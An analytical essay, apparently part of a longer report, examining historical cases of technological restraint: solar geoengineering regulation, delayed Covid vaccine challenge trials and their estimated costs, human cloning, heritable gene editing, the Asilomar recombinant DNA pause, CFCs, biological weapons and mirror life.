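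American politicians have mostly moved the other way. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Many supporters of these laws were worried about "chemtrails", a conspiracy theory that aircraft are already spraying the public with chemicals. The bans therefore do not reflect a careful judgement about stratospheric cooling, and the states gave up almost nothing by passing them, because nobody was about to deploy it there. The federal Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from Make Sunsets in 2025. Hannah Safford, a former White House adviser, told Hiar that American government had shown more interest in banning climate science than in governing new technology.

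International rules remain weak. Parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity have adopted what IO+ calls a de facto moratorium on large-scale use, but it does not explicitly prohibit small commercial research. The United States never joined the convention. Two resolutions on reflecting sunlight were proposed at the UN Environment Assembly, but governments adopted neither. Switzerland campaigned unsuccessfully for the United Nations to regulate the field and study its risks. Green reports in *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream* that a UN Environment Programme working paper describes the technology as a last resort.

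The taboo on discussing geoengineering has largely gone. In October 2026 more than 250 researchers, campaigners and funders met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. Joshua Elliott, whose programme organised the meeting, told Heatmap that the world had passed every threshold at which existing climate policy could work. In the same month, the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) gave policy-makers four scenarios, set in 2036, to practise making decisions about stratospheric particles.

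Nobody has yet deployed solar geoengineering on a scale that could cool the planet. In December, Kushnir (2026) and three co-authors, including a co-founder of Stardust, accepted in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that the world had not decided whether to use the technology. Private investors can pay for the research that public funders avoided, but Stardust's business depends on governments becoming customers, and it would probably need at least the tacit consent of both the United States and China.

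## Covid challenge trials: why they came late and what the delay cost

Deliberately infecting volunteers was an established research method before Covid, unlike solar geoengineering. In March 2020 several scientists and ethicists proposed using it to test Covid vaccines. Doctors in London infected the first volunteers a year later, when Britain and the United States were already vaccinating the public. Most of the evidence suggests that the delay was due more to the time needed to prepare a challenge trial than to cautious regulators and ethics review boards. Heninger, in his case study for AI Impacts, considers the regulators and boards the main cause.

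### Two ways to test a vaccine

Researchers first test a new vaccine for safety and dose in small trials (phases 1 and 2). In phase 3 they find out whether it works. They give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo, send them home and wait for some of them to catch the disease. Efficacy is the share of infections that the vaccine prevents:

efficacy = 1 − (infection rate with the vaccine ÷ infection rate with the placebo)

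These field trials have to be large because most participants are never exposed to the virus. If 1% of 15,000 people given a placebo become infected over several months, there will be 150 cases. A group of the same size given a vaccine with 50% efficacy would have about 75. With only 100 people in each group, researchers would expect at most one case per group, which is too few to tell whether the vaccine works.

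In a challenge trial, researchers expose every volunteer to the virus. Suppose they give 200 volunteers the vaccine and 50 a placebo, and the virus infects 90% of the placebo group. A vaccine with 50% efficacy would cut the infection rate among the vaccinated to 45%, and a trial of 250 people is large enough to detect that difference.

But a challenge trial takes much more preparation. A laboratory has to choose a strain of the virus and grow it to the standard required for medicines. As *Vaccines for COVID-19* explains, this work needs a high-containment laboratory. Researchers then give a few unvaccinated volunteers a very small dose and increase it in later groups until most volunteers become infected without becoming severely ill. The researchers also need isolation rooms with hospital care, where volunteers stay until they can no longer infect others.

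Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates*, estimated how long each step would take.

| Step | Field trial | Challenge trial |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | none (already complete) | 30–120 days |
| Recruitment | 120 days for 30,000 people | 1 day for 250 people |
| Two doses, then time for immunity to develop | 56 days | 56 days |
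| Monitoring for infection | 180 days | 14 days |
| Analysis and official review | 120 days | 120 days |
| Total | 476 days | 221–311 days |

They assumed that a challenge trial would also need a safety study of 5,000 people, because regulators would be unlikely to approve a vaccine that only 200 people had received. The safety study would add no time, since researchers could run it during the official review.

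### How review boards began

Challenge trials are much older than the rules that govern them. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner gave an eight-year-old boy cowpox and then exposed him to smallpox to show that he was immune. In 1900 Walter Reed, a US Army doctor studying yellow fever in Cuba, wrote the first consent form that stated a study's risks. Four participants died, and public anger in the United States ended the research.

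Between 1954 and 1971, American researchers infected mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook School with hepatitis. The Tuskegee study caused similar outrage, though it was not a challenge trial because the men already had syphilis. Congress responded to these and other scandals with the National Research Act of 1974, which created institutional review boards.

According to AI Impacts, researchers cannot appeal against an ethics board's decision. Although boards are blamed more for harm in trials they approve than for harm caused by blocking trials, they have approved many challenge trials, for diseases including malaria, cholera and dengue. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 276 trials worldwide between 1980 and 2021, far more than the 60 or so that Korzekwa counted. Of the more than 15,000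 participants, 24 had serious adverse events, and none died or suffered permanent damage.

### Three attempts

*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) was the first academic proposal for a Covid challenge trial. Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith wanted to replace phase 3 with a challenge trial of about 100 people aged 20 to 45, followed by a safety study in which at least 3,000 people, including the elderly, would receive the vaccine. They thought this could make a vaccine available several months earlier. A new organisation, 1Day Sooner, eventually found 38,000 people in 166 countries willing to take part in challenge trials.

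Even some sceptics accepted that a challenge trial might become necessary if lockdowns left too few infections for a field trial to finish. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) describes how three groups prepared for challenge trials and why only one went ahead.

Johnson & Johnson had more reason than its main rivals to prepare for a challenge trial. Pfizer and Moderna began phase 3 trials on 27 July 2020 and told Congress that month that they had no plans for challenge trials. Johnson & Johnson was about two months behind and worried that too little virus would be circulating by the time its phase 3 trial started, so it paid to produce a challenge strain with Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands. But infections rose that autumn, the phase 3 trial went quickly, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in February 2021,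 before the strain and the dose-finding study were ready.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) moved slowly on challenge trials. Matthew Memoli, an NIH researcher, suggested preparing one in early March 2020. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious disease institute, asked him to write a protocol in July, and in August the NIH hired a laboratory at Colorado State University to make the virus. Fauci called challenge trials a "Plan C or D". The virus was not ready until after regulators had authorised the first vaccines, and the NIH never used Memoli's protocol.

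The British partnership thought a trial would be worthwhile even if it did not speed up the first vaccines. In May 2020 Kate Bingham, the head of the government's Vaccine Taskforce, asked Garth Rapeport, a specialist in respiratory disease, to explore running one. Imperial College London and hVIVO, a company that runs challenge trials, started work before they knew whether the government would pay. In October the government committed £33.6 million.

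The partners had different motives. The head of hVIVO's parent company told shareholders it was lucky that a competitor did not want to risk working with Covid. Some critics thought British politicians mainly wanted national prestige.

The main purpose of the first British study was to find a dose of virus for later trials. It also tracked how infections developed, but it did not test a vaccine. *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform*, a review of vaccine research, says the researchers sought volunteers aged 18 to 30 without risk factors such as heart disease or diabetes. From March 2021 they put virus into the noses of 36 people at the Royal Free Hospital in London. The dose was ten times the amount that infects half of the cell cultures exposed to it.

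The Imperial team reported its results in 2022, leaving out two volunteers who turned out to have antibodies already. Of the other 34, 18 became infected. Sixteen of those had mild or moderate symptoms, and nobody became seriously ill. The smallest planned dose had infected about half of the volunteers, which was what the researchers needed for later studies.

### Could a challenge trial have been faster?

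Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have produced a vaccine two months earlier. He assumes that researchers had finished preparing by July 2020, when Pfizer and Moderna began phase 3. A challenge trial would then have taken two months, whereas the actual trials took four.

The assumption about July is hard to defend. Heninger gives the same usual preparation time as Weijer, 12 to 18 months, and a minimum of eight. Even at that minimum, researchers would have had to start in November 2019 to be ready by July, before anyone had identified the virus. If they had started when the first proposals appeared, in March 2020, they would have been ready in November at the earliest, when Pfizer and Moderna announced their results.

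Plotkin and Caplan, who also proposed challenge trials early in the pandemic, hoped preparation would take only a few months. In *Accelerating Development of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccines*, Deming, Michael and colleagues (2020) expected it to take a year or more at the usual pace. The British partnership took ten months from Bingham's request to the first infection, and it still had to find the right dose. At that pace, a team that began in March 2020 would have infected its first volunteer in January 2021.

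The NIH's experience makes Heninger's timetable look slightly more plausible. Its laboratory needed at least three and a half months to make the virus, and possibly much longer. If it had started in early March and taken the minimum time, it would have had the virus by late June. Finding the dose would have taken several more weeks. The timetable was just about possible, but only if the NIH had accepted Memoli's suggestion immediately and nothing had gone wrong.

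In Berry and colleagues' model, the time a challenge trial saves also depends on how long it takes to prepare. In the best case, the challenge trial is more than eight months faster than a traditional field trial. But they also modelled an adaptive field trial, in which researchers check the results at intervals and stop as soon as the answer is clear. If the vaccine is 50% effective and the public becomes more careful when deaths rise, the challenge trial is about a month faster than the adaptive trial with 30 days of preparation, but about a month slower with 90.

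The real field trials were faster than any trial in the model. Americans outside the trials received their first doses on 14 December, 140 days after phase 3 began on 27 July. Much of the difference came from the official review, which took weeks instead of the 120 days that Berry and colleagues assumed. Without the review, their fastest challenge trial takes 101 days. If preparation for it had started on 27 July, it would have produced a result on 5 November, about when Pfizer and Moderna got theirs.

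### Skipping the laboratory virus

Heninger also considers a more radical plan, in which researchers would have exposed volunteers directly to people who were ill with Covid, without needing to grow the virus. He estimates that if researchers had done this in March 2020, they could have known by May which vaccines worked, six months earlier than they did. He calls this very speculative, partly because he had found no detailed plan for such a trial.

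*Testing SARS-CoV-2 vaccine efficacy through deliberate natural viral exposure* (Eyal and Lipsitch, 2021) proposed a trial in which vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers would spend time with several infected people in a room with the windows shut, talking or singing together. Researchers would first find a suitable length of exposure, as they find a suitable dose in an ordinary challenge trial. They would have less control over how much virus each person received, but they could start much sooner.

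Even this plan could not have produced useful results by May. Phase 2 trials of the leading vaccines began only around then, so researchers were still learning which doses to use. *Vaccines at Velocity* (Więcek, Johnston and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a trial of this kind could have finished by September.

Regulators also needed to know that the vaccines were safe. In autumn 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for at least two months of data after the second dose for most trial participants. Więcek and colleagues estimate that developers could have met this requirement in late August at the earliest, if they had started large safety trials much sooner. Regulators might then have approved the vaccines in September, about three months earlier than they did. Approving them six months earlier would have required the FDA to accept much weaker evidence of safety.

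The need for a large safety study also weakens the case for a challenge trial when a disease is spreading quickly. Researchers would already be vaccinating thousands of people and following them for months. If they also gave a similar number a placebo, enough people might catch the virus to show whether the vaccine worked. A challenge trial has a clearer advantage when infections are rare. In *Evaluating use cases for human challenge trials in accelerating SARS-CoV-2 vaccine development*, Nguyen, Bakerlee and McKelvey (2021) thought such trials would be most useful for vaccines that had not yet been tested in humans.

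### Would the results apply to older people?

Challenge trials recruit healthy young adults because Covid is least dangerous to them, but older people needed the vaccine most. A vaccine that protects a 25-year-old may work less well in an 80-year-old, whose immune system is weaker. Because the trials exclude people at high risk, they also cannot show how well a vaccine prevents severe illness.

Eyal and Lipsitch suggest two ways around this. If researchers could identify an immune response that reliably indicates protection, such as a certain level of antibodies, they could check whether older people developed it after vaccination. Alternatively, health officials could first vaccinate care home staff, to protect residents indirectly while a field trial continued.

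Neither solution is complete, because in 2020 nobody knew which immune response to measure, and indirect protection works only if the vaccine stops people from passing on the virus. Field trials have a similar weakness, since they may include too few older people who become infected. But the Pfizer and Moderna trials enrolled tens of thousands of people, which gave regulators much more evidence than a challenge trial of 250 would have.

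### What two months were worth

Heninger bases his main estimate of the cost of delay on the Institute for Progress's figures for the whole pandemic in the United States: $10–22 trillion, including 1.1–1.4 million deaths. He spreads these evenly over 25 months and takes two months' worth:

- $10–22 trillion ÷ 25 × 2 = $0.8–1.8 trillion
- 1.1–1.4 million deaths ÷ 25 × 2 = about 90,000–110,000 deaths

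He also tries a simpler comparison. Covid killed 540,000 Americans in the year to mid-March 2021, when few people had been vaccinated, and 430,000 in the following year. The difference is about 9,000 deaths a month, which he rounds to 10,000. Two months of earlier vaccination would therefore have saved about 20,000 lives.

The estimates differ by a factor of about five because the larger one includes every death in two average months, as if earlier vaccines would have ended the pandemic two months sooner. The smaller one is only the difference in deaths between a month without vaccines and a month with them. That difference is small because Americans still died of Covid at about 80% of the earlier rate after vaccines arrived.

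The larger estimate is probably too high, since vaccines did not end the pandemic. The smaller one is probably too low, because without vaccines many more people would have died in the second year as new variants spread and people took fewer precautions. Earlier doses would also have arrived before the winter wave, which killed about 200,000 Americans in the first three months of 2021.

Więcek and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to actual deaths and vaccinations, then moved vaccination forward by 30, 60 or 90 days. In the model, vaccinating 30 days earlier saved 53,000 American lives by July 2021, and vaccinating 90 days earlier saved 130,000. By January 2022 the range had narrowed to 45,000–65,000, because people vaccinated earlier also lost their protection earlier and some died in a later wave.

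A gain of two months would presumably fall within that last range. Two months is about half of Heninger's larger estimate and two to three times his smaller one. If his financial estimate is too high by the same proportion, two months were worth roughly $0.4–0.9 trillion to the United States.

A shortage of doses would probably not have prevented a gain of this size. The American government had paid companies to produce doses before the trials ended, and in the model the supply ran short in the United States only when vaccination began 90 days early. The estimate depends more on assumptions about how well and how long the vaccines protect people. Some plausible changes to these assumptions reduce the estimated number of lives saved by a third or a half. The researchers worked for 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for challenge trials, but they stress that their results are uncertain.

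To estimate the global loss, Heninger multiplies the American financial cost by four and the deaths by six. This gives about $3–7 trillion and 540,000–660,000 lives, or 120,000 lives with the simpler comparison. But these figures depend on the assumption that other countries would also have received vaccines two months earlier. Many poorer countries were waiting for doses to become available, so faster US approval might have helped them very little.

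These estimates also leave out the risk that preparation would have finished too late. Więcek and colleagues include that risk in an example of spending $100 million on faster testing, with a 10% chance of speeding up approval and a 33% chance that the vaccine succeeds. On average, this would save about 3,300 lives in Britain and the United States. They put the cost at about $300 per life, but $100 million divided by 3,300 is about $30,000.

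Even at $30,000 per life saved, preparing challenge trials would be a bargain, since American agencies value a life at around $10 million. Governments therefore had good reason to prepare the trials in early 2020 in case they were needed, although they probably would not have been.

### Risk, consent and public trust

The estimated risk to volunteers fell sharply during 2020. In March, data from China suggested that Covid killed about 1 in 3,300 of the young people it infected. By the time the Imperial team submitted its plans for ethical review, British health records suggested a risk of death of 1 in 250,000 for a 30-year-old with no risk factors. In a trial that infected 250 people, the chance of at least one death would be about 7% at the earlier rate and 0.1% at the later one.

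Waiting for better data therefore made a trial much easier to justify, but it also used up the months in which a trial could have saved the most lives. Meanwhile, doctors were learning that Covid could cause lasting illness even in young people, which the death rate does not measure.

Eyal and colleagues argued that a challenge trial would add less risk than it appeared to, because volunteers from badly affected areas might well catch Covid anyway and would receive better care in the trial. This argument is less convincing if a vaccine is only months away, since many of those volunteers could avoid infection until it arrives.

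Weijer objected that Covid had no cure, but that was also true of some diseases in earlier challenge trials. Lambkin‐Williams and DeVincenzo (2020), in *A COVID‐19 human viral challenge model*, describe developing trials for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of chest infections, when it had no effective treatment. But healthy adults usually recover from RSV without treatment, and in early 2020 doctors could not be as confident that they would recover from Covid.

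In *The Challenge for Coronavirus Vaccine Testing*, Steuwer (2024) defends challenge trials but rejects the comparison with rock climbing that Flanigan also draws. We may have no right to stop a climber, but researchers ask volunteers to take a risk and enable them to take it. Steuwer argues that researchers therefore have to show that the sacrifice is neither pointless nor excessive.

Steuwer thinks trials with healthy young people can pass this test, because the risk is comparable to donating a kidney. He would not let researchers expose someone to a high risk of death for a tiny chance of ending a pandemic, even if the average number of lives saved looked favourable. He also thinks the ethics depend partly on timing, because infecting volunteers is pointless if a field trial will give the same answer just as quickly.

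Other critics worried that payment might exploit poor people, or that American volunteers might lack health care after the trial. The largest concern was that a healthy volunteer's death might make people suspicious of vaccines in general, and that many more could die as a result. According to Rosenheck, this risk was harder to measure than the risk to volunteers but may have mattered most.

In Więcek and colleagues' model, starting vaccination 30 days early would still save 40,000 American lives by July 2021 if a loss of trust cut demand for vaccines by 10%, compared with 53,000 at normal demand. The benefit would shrink much further if people stayed reluctant beyond the summer.

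### Did review boards cause the delay?

Rosenheck's history includes no case of a review board rejecting a Covid challenge trial, and the British researchers obtained ethical approval. Johnson & Johnson lost interest because its field trial finished first, and Pfizer and Moderna never wanted a challenge trial. The NIH's leaders were sceptical for reasons including the risk to volunteers, the lack of a treatment, the long preparation and the better data they expected from field trials.

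Boards may still have had an indirect effect, since a company that expects a slow or hostile review may never apply. But ethical caution had its clearest effect at the NIH, where leaders waited about five months after Memoli's suggestion before ordering the virus. They depended on public trust and would have faced severe criticism if a volunteer had died. AI Impacts describes a similar asymmetry of blame, but here it affected the people who could fund a trial more than the boards that would have reviewed it.

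Pfizer's and Moderna's choices also suggest that the temptation to run challenge trials was weaker than AI Impacts assumes. Both companies stood to profit from a head start, yet they chose field trials, which were ready to begin and would give regulators stronger evidence. Ethical concerns delayed preparation for a challenge trial, but preparing earlier would probably have saved little or no time on the first vaccines.

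### Challenge trials since 2021

*Assessing the risks of current COVID-19 challenge trials systematically* reports that a large international collaboration has now started a new series of Covid challenge trials. It concludes that the risks are clearly acceptable for eligible participants and may count as "minimal". Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that a participant's risk of death is now about 1 in 540,000, and give a risk of up to 1 in 300,000 for an ordinary car journey.

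It is less clear what would happen with a new and more dangerous disease. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues describe continuing disagreement over whether to set an upper limit on risk. One ethicist proposes a maximum 1% chance of death or other serious harm. Others would set no limit if the benefits were large enough, or would consult the communities affected. Existing rules may allow some flexibility, but ethics committees have little guidance on how to use it.

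Vaccine approval is a separate problem. In 2023 Więcek and colleagues found no clear regulatory framework for using challenge trials to evaluate or license vaccines. *Pandemic vaccine testing* (2022) proposes combining data from challenge and field trials, so that regulators would not have to rely on either alone. Unless regulators agree in advance what evidence they will accept, a company in the next pandemic could prepare a challenge trial in time and still not know whether it would help get its vaccine approved.

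## Human cloning, gene editing and the other listed cases

AI Impacts hasn't studied in detail several of the technologies that people most often cite as examples of restraint. It names the genetic engineering of humans, chlorofluorocarbons and biological weapons as plausible cases, but doesn't estimate what anyone gave up. Grace's 2022 list adds human cloning and the early pause in recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) is too recent for either list. Of these six, heritable gene editing comes closest to passing all four tests (feasibility, gain, restraint and reason).

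### Human cloning

To clone an animal, researchers replace the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell of the animal they want to copy, then implant the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. The 277 attempts that led to Dolly the sheep produced 29 embryos fit to implant and one lamb. In 2013 a team in Oregon made cloned human embryos and grew stem cells from them, but did not try to start a pregnancy.

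Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. Using cells from a fetus, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogates and got two healthy infants. Using cells from an adult, they implanted 181 embryos in 42 surrogates, and the only two infants born alive soon died.

Human cloning is therefore probably feasible, but it would do terrible harm. At the better of the two monkey rates, about ten women would have to carry embryos for each birth. Somebody who wanted to clone an adult might get no surviving child. Researchers would improve with practice, but there would be miscarriages and sick babies as they learned.

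The benefit of human cloning also seems small. It might appeal to grieving parents, or to infertile people who cannot have a genetically related child through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Karpf thinks the case for copying whole people was never compelling. Infigen, the company whose president called cloning easy, apparently earned most of its money by suing over patents and closed after losing a patent dispute in 2003.

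Governments restricted human cloning before anyone could find out whether people would pay for it. President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning research in 1997, and many countries later outlawed reproductive cloning. The United Nations tried to negotiate a treaty but failed, because some governments also wanted to ban cloning embryos for stem cell research. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34. The US Congress has never passed a ban. Restraint spread without a binding global agreement, much as Grace suggests it can.

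From 2006 scientists also learned to make similar stem cells from ordinary skin cells, so they had less reason to perfect human embryo cloning. Cloning passes the tests of restraint and reason, since lawmakers worried about children born through cloning and about human dignity. But it is weak evidence that people can resist a strong temptation, because hardly anyone stood to gain much.

### Heritable gene editing

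Doctors already edit the genes of patients with sickle cell disease, but those changes affect only the patient. If a doctor edits an embryo, the change can reach every cell of the future child, including eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that HIV needs to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent transmission by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the children to a large risk for little benefit. A third edited child was born later.

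A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally in December 2019, and sentenced He to three years in prison. China then made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

He's experiment counts against Karpf's argument about rogue scientists. According to the Chinese authorities, He forged his ethical approval and went ahead. Professional penalties evidently do not deter everyone, particularly when the technique is much easier than cloning. But the scandal did not lead many others to imitate him. A Russian biologist announced similar plans in 2019 but did not produce a gene-edited child.

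CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, which in embryos has caused large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. Base editing, a newer method, changes a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two studies that tried it on human embryos donated for research. Kathy Niakan's team at the University of Cambridge used it to study a gene that guides early development, and Dietrich Egli's team at Columbia University altered genes involved in cholesterol and fetal haemoglobin.

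Both teams found less chromosomal damage than the older method can cause, but some embryos were mosaics, meaning only some of their cells had the intended change, and some embryos had changes to the wrong genes. Mosaicism is especially troublesome because clinics test an embryo by removing a few cells, which could look healthy while others still carried the disease. Zoloth, an ethicist whom Hunt quotes, adds that nobody can run a trial of a pregnancy without an actual pregnancy and a child.

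Editing embryos would mainly help the rare couples whose embryos will all be affected by an inherited disease, or couples who produce very few embryos. Most couples at risk of passing on an inherited disease can already test IVF embryos and implant a healthy one. If one parent carries a single copy of a harmful dominant mutation, each embryo has a 50% chance of inheriting it. With four embryos, the chance that all of them inherit it is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%.

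NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes one such couple. Nicole Ezra has a mutation that causes growths in the bowel, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. After several rounds of IVF, she and her husband had one healthy embryo, but the pregnancy ended in miscarriage. They have donated embryos to Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, and invested in it.

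Most people with genetic diseases could have healthy children by testing embryos, so the need for editing is much smaller than the number of people with those diseases, which Cathy Tie, who runs Origin, puts at hundreds of millions. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, says testing is not enough for "a very small group of patients".

Enhancement would be a much bigger market. Companies already screen embryos for traits such as height and IQ, and Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, told NPR that the embryo-editing firms are really in the business of improving babies. Tie denies this about Origin. Intelligence and height depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so nobody can reliably change them through editing today. If that becomes possible, many more parents may want to edit their embryos.

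About 70 countries prohibit heritable gene editing. In the United States, Congress has used its annual spending law since 2015 to stop the FDA from considering trials of edited embryos. This restriction lapses if Congress fails to renew it.

UNESCO's bioethics committee opposed heritable changes in 2015, warning that they could "renew eugenics" (UN News, 2015). *UNESCO Calls for Moratorium on Edits to the Human Genome* (Schaeffer) describes its recommendation as a temporary moratorium. After He's announcement, 18 scientists and ethicists, including one of the inventors of CRISPR, proposed a fixed-length moratorium. In 2025 three organisations representing gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year one. Their members had good reason to support it, because another scandal could turn the public against treatments they already sell.

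**The companies in 2026.** Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three start-ups that aim to edit embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Tie co-founded Manhattan Genomics, which closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. She then launched Origin. She was personally involved with He Jiankui after his release, but says he has no part in the company.

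Origin was still at an early stage in October 2026, testing editors on cells, including stem cells from donated embryos. Tie hoped to gather enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift the restriction on the FDA. The law is therefore an obstacle, at least for a company that wants American customers. Alta Charo, a bioethicist and lawyer, fears that clinics will instead open in countries with looser rules. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at London's Francis Crick Institute, worries that a company in a hurry will make a mistake and set back the whole field.

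Heritable editing clearly passes the test of reason, because the main risks fall on children who cannot consent and on their descendants. It also passes the test of restraint, with one known breach. Feasibility and gain are still uncertain, but both are increasing, so restraint will become harder to maintain.

### Asilomar

Biologists learned to join DNA from different species in the early 1970s. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the work.

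In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. Researchers appear to have complied, although the letter had no legal force.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most work could resume if precautions matched the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would stay off limits.

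The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into formal guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. To meet the containment rules, a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene travelled to a military laboratory in England in 1978. The start-up Genentech and its partners built the gene from chemicals, a method the strictest rules did not cover, and succeeded first. Their insulin was the one that an FDA supervisor hesitated to approve too quickly.

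Asilomar is a good example of scientists delaying their work because of a danger that would have fallen partly on the public. It is weak evidence that people will resist money, because Genentech did not exist until 1976. In a story Karpf retells, Berg later asked the company's investors where they had been in the 1950s and 1960s, when scientists needed money for the basic research. The scientists who paused in 1974 gave up some months of scientific priority, and each knew that most rivals had stopped too.

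### Chlorofluorocarbons and biological weapons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were a commercial success for decades before anyone restricted them. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light, and the United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and AI Impacts dates the case from that year. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

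The harm from CFCs was mostly external, since extra skin cancers would occur all over the world. But the sacrifice was modest, because DuPont, the largest producer, could sell substitutes. This fits Barnett and colleagues' claim that governments can suppress a technology when good substitutes exist. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and it was easier to enforce because CFCs remain in the air, where anyone can measure them. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

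Biological weapons are much easier to hide. The United States renounced them in 1969, partly because officials thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing these weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

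In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The American government still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

The Soviet case is not an example of restraint, and the American decision was only partly made for ethical or safety reasons. Together they show that signing a treaty is weak evidence that a state has given up a weapon it wants and can develop in secret.

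### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Living things almost always use left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of all these molecules. Evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once, but scientists might eventually assemble one in a laboratory.

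According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a project to design and build mirror cells. Chinese and European public funders supported related work.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, argued in the journal Science that nobody should. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, reason as follows:

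1. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. One that entered the body through a small wound could multiply unchecked.
2. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it.
3. It could still feed, because some nutrients have no handedness and are common in nature and inside animals.
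4. It might therefore spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.
5. Safeguards would not be enough. Scientists could make the bacterium depend on a chemical not found in nature, but others could remove that dependence.

The benefits look small by comparison. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs because the body can't easily break them down. Mirror bacteria could manufacture these molecules, but chemists can already make them in other ways. Adamala and colleagues want work on the molecules to continue, but ask governments and funders to stop research that aims to create mirror bacteria.

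It is uncertain how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would compete badly and was unlikely to survive well. Some researchers also point out that the sugar structures immune systems use to recognise invaders already vary in handedness between species. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has designed experiments that could test the immune question without building anything dangerous. Its computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria.

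Institutions have responded quickly to the prospect of mirror organisms, which are probably at least ten years away. In November 2025 the American funder Renaissance Philanthropy announced that it would not support research towards them, and several other American funders have taken similar positions. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits beyond curiosity and technical ambition. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum that would help to set "red lines" (*Mirror Life*).

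The U.S. government took the firmest step on 20 July 2026. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal agencies may not fund. Institutions that receive federal money must also report any such work they do with other funds. The policy strongly encourages fully private laboratories to adopt similar controls but does not require them to, and it says that stopping private research altogether would need further legislation.

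No binding global ban exists. In The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, hosts of a September 2026 conference in Singapore say scientists still disagree about how early research should stop. The mirror ribosome is the hardest case. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, so a mirror one could produce useful drugs cheaply, but it would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell. Researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, reported a synthetic cell with ordinary handedness that could grow and divide for a few generations. The 2024 warning explicitly allowed most work of this kind, although such work could one day provide a blueprint for a mirror cell.

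Members of the group behind the warning write in Think Global Health that they know of no scientist still trying to create mirror life. That is encouraging, but scientists gave up little by stopping, since nobody could yet build the organism or expect to earn much from it. An escaped mirror bacterium would also threaten its makers, so anyone who believes the warning has a selfish reason to stop.

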